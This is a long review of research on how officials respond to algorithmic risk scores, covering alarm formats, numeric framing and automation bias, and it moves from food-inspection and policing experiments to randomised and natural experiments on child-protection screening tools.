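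The idea of grading alarms by likelihood goes back to a 1988 paper by Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz. Their participants steered a target on a screen while deciding whether four numbers indicated a signal, with help from either a coloured light or a synthetic voice. Likelihood information could improve how participants divided their attention between the tasks, without necessarily adding to their load. But the study had only four participants, and Wiczorek and Manzey treat it as exploratory.

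These experiments don't isolate the effect of colour. The Berlin displays paired every light with a message such as "molecular weight is possibly too high", and Zhou's coloured bars carried written labels. The experiments compare different numbers of levels, so they can't show whether a red light makes people more cautious than the word "danger" in black type.

### "20%" and "20 out of every 100"

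A percentage and a count out of 100 express the same risk, but some professionals treat the count as more alarming. The best-known evidence comes from *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication* (Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor, 2000), which surveyed forensic psychologists and psychiatrists. They read case summaries of patients in hospital with mental disorders and judged whether each patient would harm someone within six months of leaving.

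In one comparison, clinicians deciding whether to discharge a patient, "Mr. Jones", read another expert's estimate of his risk. Among those told that 20 out of every 100 similar patients would commit an act of violence, 41% refused to discharge him, compared with 21% of those told that similar patients had a 20% chance of committing one. Slovic, Peters and colleagues report these figures in *Affect, Risk, and Decision Making* and attribute the gap to the images each wording brings to mind. In follow-up studies, a 10% or 20% chance made people imagine one person who was unlikely to hurt anyone, while counts of patients made them imagine the violent ones, such as "some guy going crazy and killing someone".

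In a related experiment, people could win a dollar by drawing a red jelly bean from a bowl. Many chose a bowl with 7 red beans out of 100 over a bowl with 1 red bean out of 10. They knew their chances were worse, but seven winning beans felt better than one. People seem to picture the top number of the fraction and neglect the bottom one.

Either group of clinicians may have been right, because the right cut-off depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is, as it does for licences. But the wording doesn't change how harmful the mistakes are. If two hospitals had the same policy but worded the same form differently, one might detain twice as many patients as the other at this level of risk.

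This evidence is limited because the clinicians were answering a postal questionnaire, and response rates were below half in all three of the project's surveys, according to the data record, Slovic and Monahan (2013), *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication, 1996-1998*. In *Communicating violence risk*, Monahan, Heilbrun and colleagues (2002) put similar questions to 226 experienced clinical psychologists with an interest in forensic work. The count again made people more cautious, as did a vivid description of the violence, but both affected only those who worked in forensic facilities. It isn't obvious whether a food inspector or visa officer would respond like the forensic staff or like the other psychologists.

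The format has a different effect when clinicians produce the estimate themselves. In the 2000 paper, those who answered on a frequency scale gave lower average estimates than those who answered on a probability scale. But among clinicians who gave the same estimate, those who used the frequency scale rated the patient as more dangerous. Perhaps "20 out of 100" feels like a larger risk than the equivalent probability, so people choose a smaller number to express the same level of worry.

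Clinicians also gave lower estimates when the response scale offered finer distinctions among small probabilities, and neither instruction nor a switch to frequencies removed the effect. *Probability, Danger, and Coercion* reports the same dependence on the response scale, including among forensic clinicians, and interprets it as evidence that people don't hold a consistent number in mind. An agency that asks inspectors to enter their own estimates of risk could therefore change their answers by redesigning a drop-down menu. If it then used those estimates to check or update a risk score, the menu would affect the score as well.

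### "High risk" or a percentage

Labels make people distinguish more sharply between cases. In 2014 Varela and colleagues tested 211 people who had reported for jury duty, according to Palo Alto University's *Juror Ratings of Risk Appear Dependent Upon Communication Format in Static-99R Reports*. Everyone read about a sexual offender who had scored either 1 or 6 on the Static-99R, a tool for estimating the risk of reoffending. The report expressed the score as a category label such as "high", as a risk relative to other sexual offenders, or as the percentage of similar offenders who had reoffended within five years.

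Readers then rated how likely he was to reoffend, how dangerous he was and how strictly officials should supervise him, each from 1 to 6. With category labels, they rated the high scorer as clearly riskier than the low scorer. With relative risks, the difference was small and not statistically significant. With percentages, the most precise of the three formats, they gave the two men nearly identical ratings.

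The label helped readers tell the men apart, but they also rated the high scorer as notably more dangerous when they saw the label than when they saw either kind of number. The experiment doesn't establish that the higher rating was closer to his real risk.

In every format, readers who saw a low score tended to call it unimportant and hard to understand, especially when it came as a label or a relative risk. Nearly all the participants thought the offender would probably reoffend, whatever they had read. The researchers suggest confirmation bias as an explanation, since a low score contradicts what many people believe about sexual offenders. If inspectors react similarly, a green label will do little to change their view of a business they already distrust, although an inspector has usually seen far more businesses than a juror has seen offenders.

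Mock jurors at a simulated hearing on whether to detain a sexual offender showed a similar pattern across four levels of risk on the same tool. They were more likely to detain offenders at higher levels when the testimony used labels, but not when it used numbers. They generally overestimated the chance of reoffending, most of all when they heard a label for one of the higher levels.

*Same Score, Different Audience, Different Message*, an adaptation of the 2014 experiment, links perceptions of an offender's risk to the reader's personality as well as to the score. The clinicians surveyed by Slovic and colleagues also sorted patients into high, medium and low risk, and they could give the same estimated likelihood a higher rating if they had estimated it on a frequency scale. If the response form can change which numbers experts in one field call "high", an agency can't assume that the word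 means the same thing to an inspector and to the licensing officer who reads her report.

One remedy is for everyone to use the same defined levels. The Justice Center of the Council of State Governments, an American organisation, developed a five-level system for criminal justice. In a critical review, *Critical considerations in the development and interpretation of common risk language*, Hogan (2020) agrees that current practice has well-documented inconsistencies, but questions whether one system suits every kind of offending and every tool. Hilton, Scurich and Helmus (2015) had earlier introduced a special issue of a journal on risk communication with a review, *Communicating the Risk of Violent and Offending Behavior*.

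The choice between relative and absolute numbers also matters. If a drug cuts deaths from 4% of patients to 3%, a leaflet could say that survival rises from 96% to 97%, or that deaths fall by a quarter. Researchers in Geneva surveyed every doctor in the area and recently hospitalised patients about a hypothetical treatment, presenting its results in different ways like these, according to I.M. Matters' *Risk framing alters perception of benefit; doctors just as prone as patients* (2011). About 800 doctors and 730 patients replied. The treatment seemed most beneficial when the survey gave the relative fall in deaths and least beneficial when it gave survival rates. The presentation influenced doctors about as much as patients.

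That evidence suggests that professional training offers little protection. An inspector could read that red premises are 8.4 times as likely to be in breach as green ones, or that 65% of red premises have no serious breach. Both statements are correct for the previous section's example, but which one she reads might well change how she approaches the next red kitchen. The jury experiment is a reason for some caution in applying the Geneva result, though, because relative risks had no great effect on jurors. They were judging how dangerous a man was, and most had already made up their minds about him, whereas doctors and patients were judging the benefit of a treatment.

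Combining formats seems to help. In Geneva, people who saw absolute mortality, absolute survival and the relative reduction together gave the most accurate answers. *Communicating violence risk during testimony* tested several formats on 155 people who had served on criminal juries. The summary in Palo Alto University's *Fairness, objectivity, and probability* recommends that expert witnesses present the risk in more than one form, together with a plan for managing it, so that jurors don't overestimate it. An inspector might see "red, 35%, about 35 in every 100 businesses like this one", though these experiments didn't test that combination on a screen she has ten seconds to read.

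### Confidence, evidence and reasons

Zhou's graded alarm used words to show how certain the estimate was, but it did not improve accuracy at any of the three levels of reliability. Students with the 70% detector still rated it highest for competence and perceived reliability, and said in interviews that they wanted more information even if it slowed them down. Those with the 90% detector preferred a third design, which hid every bag marked "Safe" so that they had to check only the flagged ones.

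These ratings are weak evidence. Zhou compared the alarms on five aspects of trust at three levels of reliability, and only one of the 15 comparisons showed a significant difference, which could easily have arisen by chance. Even so, the preferences are a warning that officials who ask for a confidence rating may like it without making better decisions, so an agency can't rely on a satisfaction survey to find out whether the rating helps.

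Access to the underlying evidence has a much clearer effect. Half of the participants in Wiczorek and Manzey's experiment could click on an alert to see the raw data, a picture with 15 green marks for a sound container or 16 for a faulty one. These participants made far fewer wrong decisions than the rest. With the two-state alarm, they checked 92% of the alerts and accepted only 1% without checking. With the graded alarm, they checked just as many amber alerts but only 37% of the red ones, and acted on the other reds at once. Both groups were equally accurate, but those with the graded alarm spent less time checking, which helped them get more of their other work done.

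Manzey and colleagues also found that people were much less likely to ignore unreliable alarms when they could check them. This held even when checking took more effort, but the effect varied with how busy people were, which matters for an inspectorate with a backlog. The laboratory check was also unusually good, because a few seconds of counting removed all doubt. An inspector who reads a business's file before a visit may find last year's breaches, but she can't learn from it whether there are mice in the kitchen today.

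The effect of reasons is harder to assess because none of these experiments varied them while holding the risk constant. Zhou's detector gave a kind of reason by drawing a red rectangle around any suspicious item, but it did this with every type of alarm. The closest evidence is the effect of vivid description that Monahan and colleagues found among forensic staff. If this effect applied to inspectors, "rat droppings in the flour" beside a score of 34% would prompt more visits than "pest control breach", even if both referred to the same entry in the record. Adding reasons to a display so that officials can question the score might then make them follow it more readily.

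The same concern applies to risk summaries written by language models, which choose the label, the type of number and the details together. No published experiment appears to have tested how officials respond to these summaries.

### Which effects recur

The best-supported effect is that people answer fewer alerts when more of them are false. When a display has several levels, people also concentrate on the top ones, as they did in both of the 2014 Berlin experiments. It is less certain that they then make better decisions, because the gains came mainly from one laboratory and neither the aircraft experiment nor Zhou's found any.

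Two experiments with jurors or mock jurors found that labels had an effect, but both used the same tool and the same emotive kind of crime. Two surveys found that clinicians were more cautious when risk was shown as a count than as a percentage, although the surveys shared some researchers and the later one found the effect only among forensic staff. Studies in medicine and jury research support the claim that several formats work better together, but they tested different combinations.

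Three results each come from a single study: the similar susceptibility of doctors and patients to relative figures, the effect of vivid description on forensic staff, and the harm from grading a 90% reliable detector. The Geneva result is the most secure because it comes from about 1,500 people. Zhou's is the least secure, but it is the only one in which people did worse than the software would have done alone.

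## Experiments on how far officials follow a score

To find out whether people trust a score too much, researchers have to show them one that is wrong or conflicts with other evidence, and see what they do. Unlike the experiments on formats, several of these tested officials: Dutch civil servants and police officers, and British food inspectors. There is little evidence from these experiments that officials follow advice blindly, but some of the experiments could easily have missed it.

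### How over-trust arises

Suppose a café owner applies for a licence and the software marks her red because it has attached a previous tenant's breaches to her address. Her lease, which is in the file, shows that she moved in afterwards. An officer who refuses her anyway makes an *error of commission*, which means following a wrong alert. Now suppose the software marks another applicant green, and the officer never opens a letter in the file about a food poisoning outbreak. That is an *error of omission*, which means missing a problem because the software didn't flag it. Omissions are harder for an agency to find, because a refused applicant may appeal and produce her lease, while an applicant who gets a licence has no reason to complain.

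One cause of both errors is limited attention. An officer who checks the files behind 50 scores and finds all 50 scores correct learns that checking wastes her time, so she is likely to skip it on the 51st. Skipping the check is reasonable, since the agency bought the software to save her from reading every file. Accurate scores therefore lead to more over-trust than inaccurate ones. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) cites research in which complex tasks and time pressure increased over-reliance, and both are common in most licensing offices.

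Officers also defer to a score because they believe it draws on more information than they have. This is often true, since the score may use thousands of businesses' records and the officer has read one file. When the lease contradicts the red rating, she may assume that the rating reflects something she hasn't seen, especially if the screen doesn't list what went into it. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick studied errors of omission and commission in people using an automated aid. They traced omissions to lapses of vigilance, and commissions to a mixture of failing to consider other information and believing that the aid had better judgement.

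An officer may also follow the score to protect herself from blame. If she grants a licence to a red applicant who then poisons someone, the record will show that she overrode a warning. In the earlier licensing example, a wrongful refusal cost £12,000 and preventing a breach was worth £4,000, so refusal made sense only above a 75% risk. If the officer would also pay £8,000 to avoid blame, her threshold falls to 12,000 / (12,000 + 4,000 + 8,000), or 50%. She will then refuse an applicant whose risk she puts at 60%, although by the agency's own values she should grant the licence.

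The officer's refusal looks like automation bias, but she may not believe the score. Teaching her about the software's mistakes would help little because she already suspects them. To influence her decisions, her agency would have to change what happens to officers whose reasonable overrides turn out badly.

### What the rival explanations predict

Selective adherence, disuse and automation bias can be hard to tell apart in an agency's records. Suppose the officer handles many applications like the café owner's, all wrongly marked red and all with a document in the file that shows the mistake. She distrusts some of the applicants for reasons of her own. The table gives invented refusal rates.

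| | No score shown | Automation bias | Selective adherence | Disuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants she distrusts | 40% | 70% | 70% | 40% |
| Applicants she trusts | 20% | 50% | 20% | 20% |

If an officer shows automation bias, a mistakenly high risk score makes her more likely to refuse any applicant. If she shows selective adherence, it makes her more likely to refuse only the applicants she already distrusted, so the software worsens an existing prejudice. If she ignores the score, which is called disuse, it doesn't affect her decisions.

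An experiment needs a group that sees no score. Without one, a researcher who finds that an officer refuses distrusted applicants more often can't tell whether the score made her harsher towards them or she was already that harsh. The score also has to be wrong, or at least doubtful, because a rise in refusals after an accurate score might only mean that the officer had learned something from it.

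*Algorithm aversion* is related to disuse but stronger, in that people prefer human judgement even when they have clear evidence that the algorithm is more accurate. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* treats aversion and automation bias as opposites, and suggests that the type of task and the level of automation indicate which is likely to dominate. If so, one agency could have both problems, with staff who approve whatever an automated queue marks green but dispute red ratings on their own cases.

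### Advice from a machine and from a person

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, ran three experiments in the Netherlands with 2,854 participants in all. Participants received a prediction of teachers' performance and other evidence that contradicted it. The researchers told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. If people give more weight to algorithms than to human experts, the first group should have followed the prediction more often.

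In the first experiment, with 605 participants, it made no significant difference whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert. The second, with 904, had the same result and also varied the teachers' ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when it concerned a teacher from a negatively stereotyped minority, as selective adherence predicts.

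The third experiment repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants, who showed neither automation bias nor selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that timing explains this. The experiment took place shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, in which Dutch authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results, so civil servants may have been unusually alert to discrimination. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers offered it after seeing the result, and the third experiment differed in both its date and its kind of participant. Civil servants might have behaved differently from the earlier participants even without the scandal, or the effect in the second experiment might have been partly due to chance.

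The comparison with human advice also tests only whether participants defer more to an algorithm than to an expert, which is narrower than what most people mean by over-trust. If participants had given far too much weight to both, the two groups would have looked the same. The experiments are good evidence against a special deference to computers, but weaker evidence that officials weigh a computer's advice correctly. An officer who relies too heavily on a score could wrongly refuse a licence even if they would have relied just as heavily on a colleague.

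### Police officers and escape routes

In *Just Like I Thought* (2023), Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen tested whether officials trust advice more when it matches their professional judgement. They surveyed Dutch street-level police officers, 124 of whom completed at least one of three scenarios: a burglary, a robbery at a cash machine and a stabbing. In each, a mock AI system predicted the offenders' escape route and recommended one of two places to wait for them. The researchers already knew from interviews with police which place officers would favour. Cash machine robbers, for example, usually leave by motorway in a fast car, so only one of the places was near the motorway.

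Officers then rated their trust in the recommendation from 1 to 7. Some also received a one-sentence explanation, for example, that robbery suspects often flee by motorway.

| Recommendation | Trust without explanation | Trust with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Matched officers' judgement | 5.26 | 5.25 |
| Went against it | 4.73 | 4.98 |

In an analysis that allowed for most officers answering several scenarios, trust was clearly higher, by 0.38 points, when the advice matched their judgement. The explanations had no significant effect on trust, though the data are compatible with anything from a slight loss to a modest gain of 0.4 points.

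Selten and colleagues conclude that officers are more prone to confirmation bias than to automation bias, but the figures can also be read more mildly. Even advice that contradicted the officers' judgement scored above the middle of the scale, so they did not dismiss it. It is also reasonable to trust such advice less. An officer who knows that these robbers nearly always take the motorway has some reason to doubt a system that sends her the other way. Her response would be a bias only if she discounted the advice by more than her experience justifies, and the study cannot measure that because the system was invented and had no track record.

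Trust was also only weakly linked to what officers did. Each extra point of trust went with about 28% higher odds of choosing the recommended location. At that rate, the 0.38-point gain from matching advice would raise the share who follow it from, say, 60% to about 62%. An officer who would have gone to the motorway anyway also counts as following the advice. A group that received no recommendation could have helped with this problem, but the researchers left it out of the analysis because it didn't bear on the hypotheses they had registered in advance.

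Neither of these Dutch projects gave people time to develop the attention problem described above, which would build up over months of correct scores. A participant who uses a system for the first time, in a survey about AI, has good reason to read the case closely. Selten and colleagues note that automation bias mainly appears in fields with a long history of highly reliable systems, and they call for research on repeated use.

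### Caseworkers and judges

Other experiments show that scores can influence public employees' judgments without overriding them. In a survey experiment with 772 social caseworkers from 39 Danish unemployment agencies, information from a decision-support system directly changed how caseworkers assessed their clients. This suggests that the caseworkers didn't simply ignore the system. It doesn't show whether they relied on it too much, since a useful prediction should change some assessments.

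Displayed predictions can also change officials' behaviour in unintended ways. In *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment*, Arni and Körtner (2026) gave employment caseworkers predictions of how long job seekers would stay out of work, hoping to shift effort towards those at risk of long-term unemployment. The caseworkers updated their beliefs and changed their behaviour, but not in the way intended. Measuring only whether they believed the predictions would have made the experiment look like a success.

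Scores seem to influence judges less. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on legal decision aids, concludes that risk tools have at most a very modest effect and finds no evidence that judges rely on them too heavily. Its evidence comes from a few tools, mostly in the United States, and it says researchers need to follow judges for longer to see whether their overrides change over time.

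### The staged kitchens

The experiment closest to an inspector's work took place in London in March 2015. The Food Standards Agency commissioned it to find out why inspectors give inconsistent ratings. Nieboer, Reader and Leardini (2015) set up two kitchens at the London School of Economics and asked 35 environmental health officers, who inspect food businesses for local authorities, to inspect both (*Consistency and cognitive influences on the expert judgement of Environmental Health Officers*).

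A real chef and an assistant worked in each kitchen, which had fridges, cleaning materials, temperature records and a partly completed food safety guide. No researcher was in the room. Officers had 30 minutes in each kitchen, then filled in a form based on the agency's own. They scored hygiene, structure and "confidence in management", which covers how far they trust the people in charge to keep food safe, and gave an overall rating from 0 to 5.

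About half the officers had read that one kitchen got a 2 at its last inspection, and the others had read that it got a 5. If the earlier score acted as an anchor, those who had read 2 should have given lower ratings. Neither the ratings nor any of the three component scores differed significantly between the two groups. Accounting for officers' age, experience and personality didn't reveal an effect either.

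The experiment in the other kitchen, where the staff were making sandwiches, tested confirmation bias. Officers learned that this was a first inspection. On entering, half of them saw a sign on the fridge facing the door that drew attention to out-of-date records, and the rest saw one showing that the staff kept raw meat separate. The other sign was in a less obvious place, so both groups could find the same facts, but in a different order. Ratings differed slightly in the direction confirmation bias predicts, but again not significantly.

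How much reassurance should an agency take from this? It depends on how large an effect the experiment could have found. For two equal groups, the smallest difference that an experiment will detect four times out of five, known as 80% power, is roughly

2.8 × *s* × √(2/*n*),

where *s* is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the ratings vary, and *n* is the number of people in each group. With about 17 officers per group and the reported standard deviation of 0.9, the answer is about 0.85 rating points. The report's own count of how many officers gave each rating implies a standard deviation nearer 1.2, which raises the answer to 1.1 points.

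The two anchors were three points apart, so the experiment could quite easily have missed an anchor that pulled ratings more than a quarter of the way towards it. A true effect of half a point would be enough to lower some businesses' published ratings by a whole point, but an experiment of this size would miss it about 63% of the time with the smaller standard deviation and 75% with the larger. Detecting it reliably would take between about 100 and 170 officers. The result therefore makes a very large anchoring effect unlikely, at least in a kitchen like this one, but can't rule out a smaller one.

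The pie kitchen was also too clean to test the anchors well. Of the 35 officers, 28 gave it a 4 or a 5, so reading "5" beforehand could not have raised their ratings much. A mediocre kitchen would have left room for the anchors to raise or lower the ratings.

The figure was also a past rating rather than a prediction. A rating of 2 from the last visit records what a colleague saw that day, and inspectors are used to finding that kitchens have improved or declined since. A computed estimate describes the kitchen as it is now, and an inspector may believe that it draws on evidence she lacks. That might make it a stronger anchor than an old rating, but it might equally be a weaker one if she trusts colleagues more than software. The Food Standards Agency's later prediction tool uses the same 0 to 5 scale, so a researcher could repeat the experiment with a predicted rating in place of the old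 one.

Nieboer and colleagues offer several explanations for the lack of an effect. An inspection is long and involves many sources of information, so a score seen early may have little influence compared with half an hour in the kitchen. Officers said they relied heavily on talking to the chef. The participants were also volunteers, most with more than ten years' experience, and some gave unusually harsh ratings, perhaps because they felt the researchers were testing them. If direct evidence protected these inspectors from the score's influence, a visa or licensing officer who never meets the applicant and has only the file and the score won't have that protection.

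The clearer finding was how much the officers disagreed. In the sandwich kitchen, 13 of them gave a rating of 1 and 10 gave a 3, and ratings ranged from 0 to 4. Most of this variation came from differences in how they scored confidence in management. The officers were largely unaware of how much they disagreed. Of the 15 who gave the pie kitchen a 5, 13 thought that more than 60% of their colleagues would do the same, but only 43% did. An inspector who overrides a predicted rating may be just as sure that her colleagues would agree with her.

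### Judging before seeing the score

An obvious remedy for anchoring is to have officials record their own judgement before they see the score. Fogliato and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested this approach with 19 veterinary radiologists who looked for abnormalities in X-rays with help from an AI tool. Those who had to give a provisional answer before seeing the tool's answer were less likely to agree with the tool, whether it was right or wrong. They also found the tool less useful and, when they disagreed with it, were less likely to want a colleague's second opinion. The extra step didn't make them slower.

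Judging first therefore made people less likely to follow good advice as well as bad. If they become equally sceptical of both, they make fewer mistakes only when the score is wrong in more than half of the cases where it differs from their first view. Suppose that officials disagree with the score in 1,000 cases, and that the score is right in 600 of them. If they follow the score 80% of the time, they accept 320 wrong scores and reject 120 right ones, for a total of 440 mistakes. If judging first cuts the rate of following to 60%, they accept 240 wrong scores and reject 240 right ones, and the total rises to 480. An agency that counted only wrong scores accepted would report a 25% improvement, because that number fell from 320 to 240.

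*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared ways of making people think before accepting an AI's suggestion. In one, people decided first and could then revise their answer. With 199 participants, these methods reduced over-reliance more than showing an explanation did. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, which is another reason not to choose a display by satisfaction survey.

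Keeping the score from inspectors can also be difficult in practice. An officer can rate a kitchen before opening its predicted rating, but if the agency sends her only to high-risk premises, she knows roughly what the score is before she arrives.

### Reasons, training and accountability

An agency can have the software display reasons or ask the official to give them. The evidence on software explanations is discouraging. They made no significant difference to the Dutch police officers' trust. In *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025), retired police officers and members of the public used a predictive policing system with explanations in text, pictures or both. Combining text and pictures increased the retired officers' trust but didn't improve their decisions, and no format helped people trust the system to the right degree.

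Requiring officials to give reasons affects their effort more directly, and the effect depends largely on which decisions need reasons. If an override requires a 15-minute note and agreement requires a single click, an officer with a full queue will agree more often, whatever she thinks of the score. Requiring reasons in both cases removes that incentive but takes more staff time. At ten minutes each, the reasons for 1,000 decisions would take about 167 hours to write.

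Training can show people a system's mistakes before they rely on it. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008), 24 people managed a simulated plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who saw some of the aid's rare failures during training checked its advice more thoroughly afterwards, but they still didn't check everything. The researchers concluded that training reduces the risk of over-reliance but doesn't remove it. Thorough checking also uses up some of the time the aid was meant to save.

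The same lesson can put people off a good system. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts, including mistakes, were less willing to rely on it than people who hadn't, even when they had seen it outperform a human. Training that shows only the software's worst errors could lead officials who trusted it too much to stop using it. It seems safer to show them a fair sample of cases, including some where the score was right and an experienced colleague was wrong, though neither experiment tested that.

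In this research, accountability means expecting to have to justify oneself to someone else. Skitka and colleagues found that people made fewer errors of both kinds when they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* describes this finding as important for experts in the public eye, such as elected judges.

But participants in a laboratory don't risk their careers when they decide whether to follow a score. An officer who expects her manager to ask whether she weighed the evidence properly has a reason to open the file and find the lease. If she expects the manager to ask only why she ignored a red warning, it is safer for her to refuse the café owner.

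## Trials and natural experiments in working agencies

Most of the experiments so far gave people invented or staged cases, but in child protection researchers have been able to study real ones. One American county showed staff a risk score only for families picked at random, another could show it only in the mornings, and a third displayed some wrong scores for more than two years without its staff knowing.

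All three counties used the score for the same decision. When a teacher, doctor or neighbour calls a hotline about a child, staff have between a few minutes and half an hour to decide whether to send an investigator. Like kitchen inspectors, they can't visit everyone, so they have to choose under time pressure, and they see a score that they are mostly free to disregard.

Staff who screen child-abuse calls also differ from inspectors in ways that affect how they use a score. Under state law, they must decide whether the caller has described abuse or neglect, but the scores predict, mainly from the family's records, whether the agency will later remove the child from home or receive another call. Staff must therefore visit after a first call alleging sexual abuse even if the score is low, and they may have no legal grounds to investigate a new call about a family with a long record. An inspector's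 score usually predicts the breach she is looking for, so she has fewer good reasons to depart from it. A missed case can also end in a child's death, which gives screening staff a strong motive to question a low score. In two of the three counties, teams made the screening decisions, whereas many inspectors plan their visits alone.

The results also apply more to inspection than to licensing, since staff were deciding whom to visit, not whom to refuse.

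### A randomised trial in Colorado

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports a trial covering 4,681 children in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022. Software randomly assigned each family to have a score or not when it first came up during the trial, and the family stayed in that group if someone reported it again. Teams of about five social workers discussed each case and had to decide unanimously.

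The screen showed a score from 1 to 20 for each child and displayed the highest score in the household most prominently, which tends to make large families look riskier. It also showed, in a corner, the chance that the agency would place the child in foster care within two years. This was under 0.5% for a score of 1, 14% for a score of 15 and 48% for a score of 20. Teams knew that risk did not rise evenly with the score, but they seem to have discussed only the score. "15 out of 20" sounds like a 75% chance of placement rather than 14%.

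Staff could already look up almost everything that went into the score. They didn't have to consult it, but they mentioned it in their notes in at least 73% of the cases where it was available. The score had no clear effect on the share of families they investigated, which stayed at about 30%, and it did not make them more likely to investigate children with high scores. A manager who checked only whether decisions matched scores would have concluded that staff were ignoring the scores.

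The children's hospital records suggest otherwise. Grimon and Mills counted several kinds of hospital visit that can indicate abuse or neglect, starting 30 days after each family entered the trial. The *p*-value in the table is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the score had no effect.

| Per 1,000 children | Without score | With score | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
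| Urgent or emergency admissions | 543 | 474 | 0.11 |
| Admissions with an injury | 166 | 132 | 0.07 |
| Visits linked to drugs or alcohol | 79 | 45 | 0.06 |
| Visits with a diagnosis of maltreatment | 12 | 10 | 0.59 |
| Children in the worst 1% for all such visits | 15 | 6 | 0.004 |

The 21% fall in injuries is the most striking result, but the data are compatible with anything from a fall of more than 40% to a very slight rise. Grimon and Mills registered six kinds of visit in advance. All six became less common, but none of the falls is significant at the usual 5% level on its own. An index that combines the six is significant (*p* = 0.046), but the researchers had not registered the index or the analysis of the worst 1% in advance.

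For 11% of the children assigned to have a score, the software temporarily failed to show it when staff tried to view it. These children did no better than those in the group without scores, which is further evidence that the effect was real. The trial is therefore fairly good evidence that the score helped children, but not of how much it helped them. Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2022) ran a trial of a similar tool in another agency, but it was too small and too disrupted by Covid to detect effects on children.

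The evidence on disparities is weaker. Without the score, girls and Hispanic and low-income children had worse hospital records than other children, and Black children probably did too. With the score, these gaps were 50% to 80% smaller, but none of the reductions is statistically distinguishable from zero. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant joint result, which Grimon and Mills withdrew after tracing it to their misuse of a statistical command.

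By the paper's figures, staff without the score were also 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children than other children with similarly low risk. With the score, the two rates were similar. But the trial included only 170 Black children, and some of the groups in this comparison may have had as few as 23, so a few families could have changed the result considerably.

### Why the score may have helped

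Staff who saw the score didn't investigate more high-scoring children. Grimon and Mills argue that the score instead prevented injuries by helping teams choose better among children with similar scores. Investigators, who didn't see the score, found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when the team had seen it, compared with 6% when the team hadn't. Children whom the teams decided not to investigate also had fewer worrying hospital visits afterwards if the team had seen the score, though this difference falls just short of statistical significance. No investigator had visited these children, so the teams had most likely become better at recognising who was safe.

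The teams' notes suggest how this happened. Teams with the score were about four percentage points more likely to use words about time, such as "new" and "prior", and about four points more likely to mention siblings or custody. Grimon and Mills think having a summary of the family's history let teams pay more attention to the current call and to what had changed. Nearly all the benefit came in difficult cases, such as those where the notes expressed uncertainty or the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes.

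The teams may also have been judging how much difference a visit would make, which is what they need to know, while the score estimates how much danger a child is in. Of the children with the highest score, 30% had already had an investigation in the previous year, and another might have achieved little. Likewise, another visit might achieve little at a restaurant that is red because of breaches an inspector found last month and is already making the owner fix.

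The trial can't show that the number itself mattered, because seeing any score, high or low, may have reminded teams to think about the family's history. A third group shown only a reminder to do so would have separated the two effects. A reminder would also be much cheaper than a predictive model.

Grimon and Mills also estimated what would have happened if the county had ignored its staff's judgement and investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. Their assumptions favoured the software. For example, they assumed that no child would have suffered from losing a visit that staff had chosen to make. Even then, selecting children by score alone would have done no better than leaving the choice to staff who could see the score. Among children with a score of 20 whom staff chose not to investigate, later harm was well above average when staff could not see the score but close to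 average when they could. Forcing staff who saw the score to investigate every such child would therefore have gained little.

### Mornings and afternoons

In *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) studied a similar tool in a large county in the western United States. Vaithianathan led the development of the Colorado tool, so she is not an outside evaluator of this kind of software. From December 2021, teams that met in the morning could see a score from 1 to 20, with a colour from green to red and a label from "very low" to "very high". Teams that met in the afternoon could not see it because of a technical limitation. The data cover October 2020 to September 2023 and contain about 130,000 observations, each for one child named in one call.

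The natural way to analyse this is a *difference-in-differences* design, which compares how two groups change over time. Suppose morning teams investigated 50% of families before the launch and 44% after it, while afternoon teams went from 45% to 43%. The morning rate fell by six points and the afternoon rate by two, so the estimated effect of the score is a four-point fall. The method accounts for lasting differences between the sessions and for changes that affect both equally. It assumes that without the score, the two rates would have changed by the same amount.

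To use this design, the researchers needed to know which families the morning teams had handled before the launch, but the timestamps were too unreliable to determine this. Haim and Vaithianathan write in the abstract that they use the design, but concede in the discussion that the timestamps made it "impossible to implement". They instead compare cases that had the score with cases that didn't, adjusting for the supervisor, the date and the details of the case. These comparisons use about 6,800 or 22,800 observations, not 130,000.

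The table gives the adjusted change in the share of families investigated, in percentage points, calculated from the paper's two sets of results.

| Risk level | Team used the score | Score was available |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | −1.8 | −3.7 |
| Low | −9.1 | −4.0 |
| Medium | −8.6 | −2.2 |
| High | −4.2 | +4.8 |
| Very high | −1.7 | +1.6 |

Haim and Vaithianathan conclude that the score led teams to investigate fewer low-risk families and had no effect on high-risk ones. That fits the first column reasonably well, but the person leading each session chose whether to consult the score and may have done so in unusual cases. The second column is the fairer comparison because it is based on whether the score was available, which didn't depend on that choice. It suggests that teams moved some investigations from low-risk to high-risk families, as expected if they gave the score some weight.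 The 8.5-point gap between the effects at "very low" and "high" is one of the clearer results in the paper.

Neither column is reliable. After the launch, morning teams investigated 48% of families and afternoon teams 37%, although the average score was the same in both sessions. The sessions must have differed in something other than risk, and the adjustments may not have accounted for it. The adjusted results also do not match Haim and Vaithianathan's report that low-risk families became more likely to get an informal assessment instead of a formal investigation. In those results, when teams used the score for a low-risk family, informal assessments became about eight percentage points less likely and formal investigations only about one point less likely.

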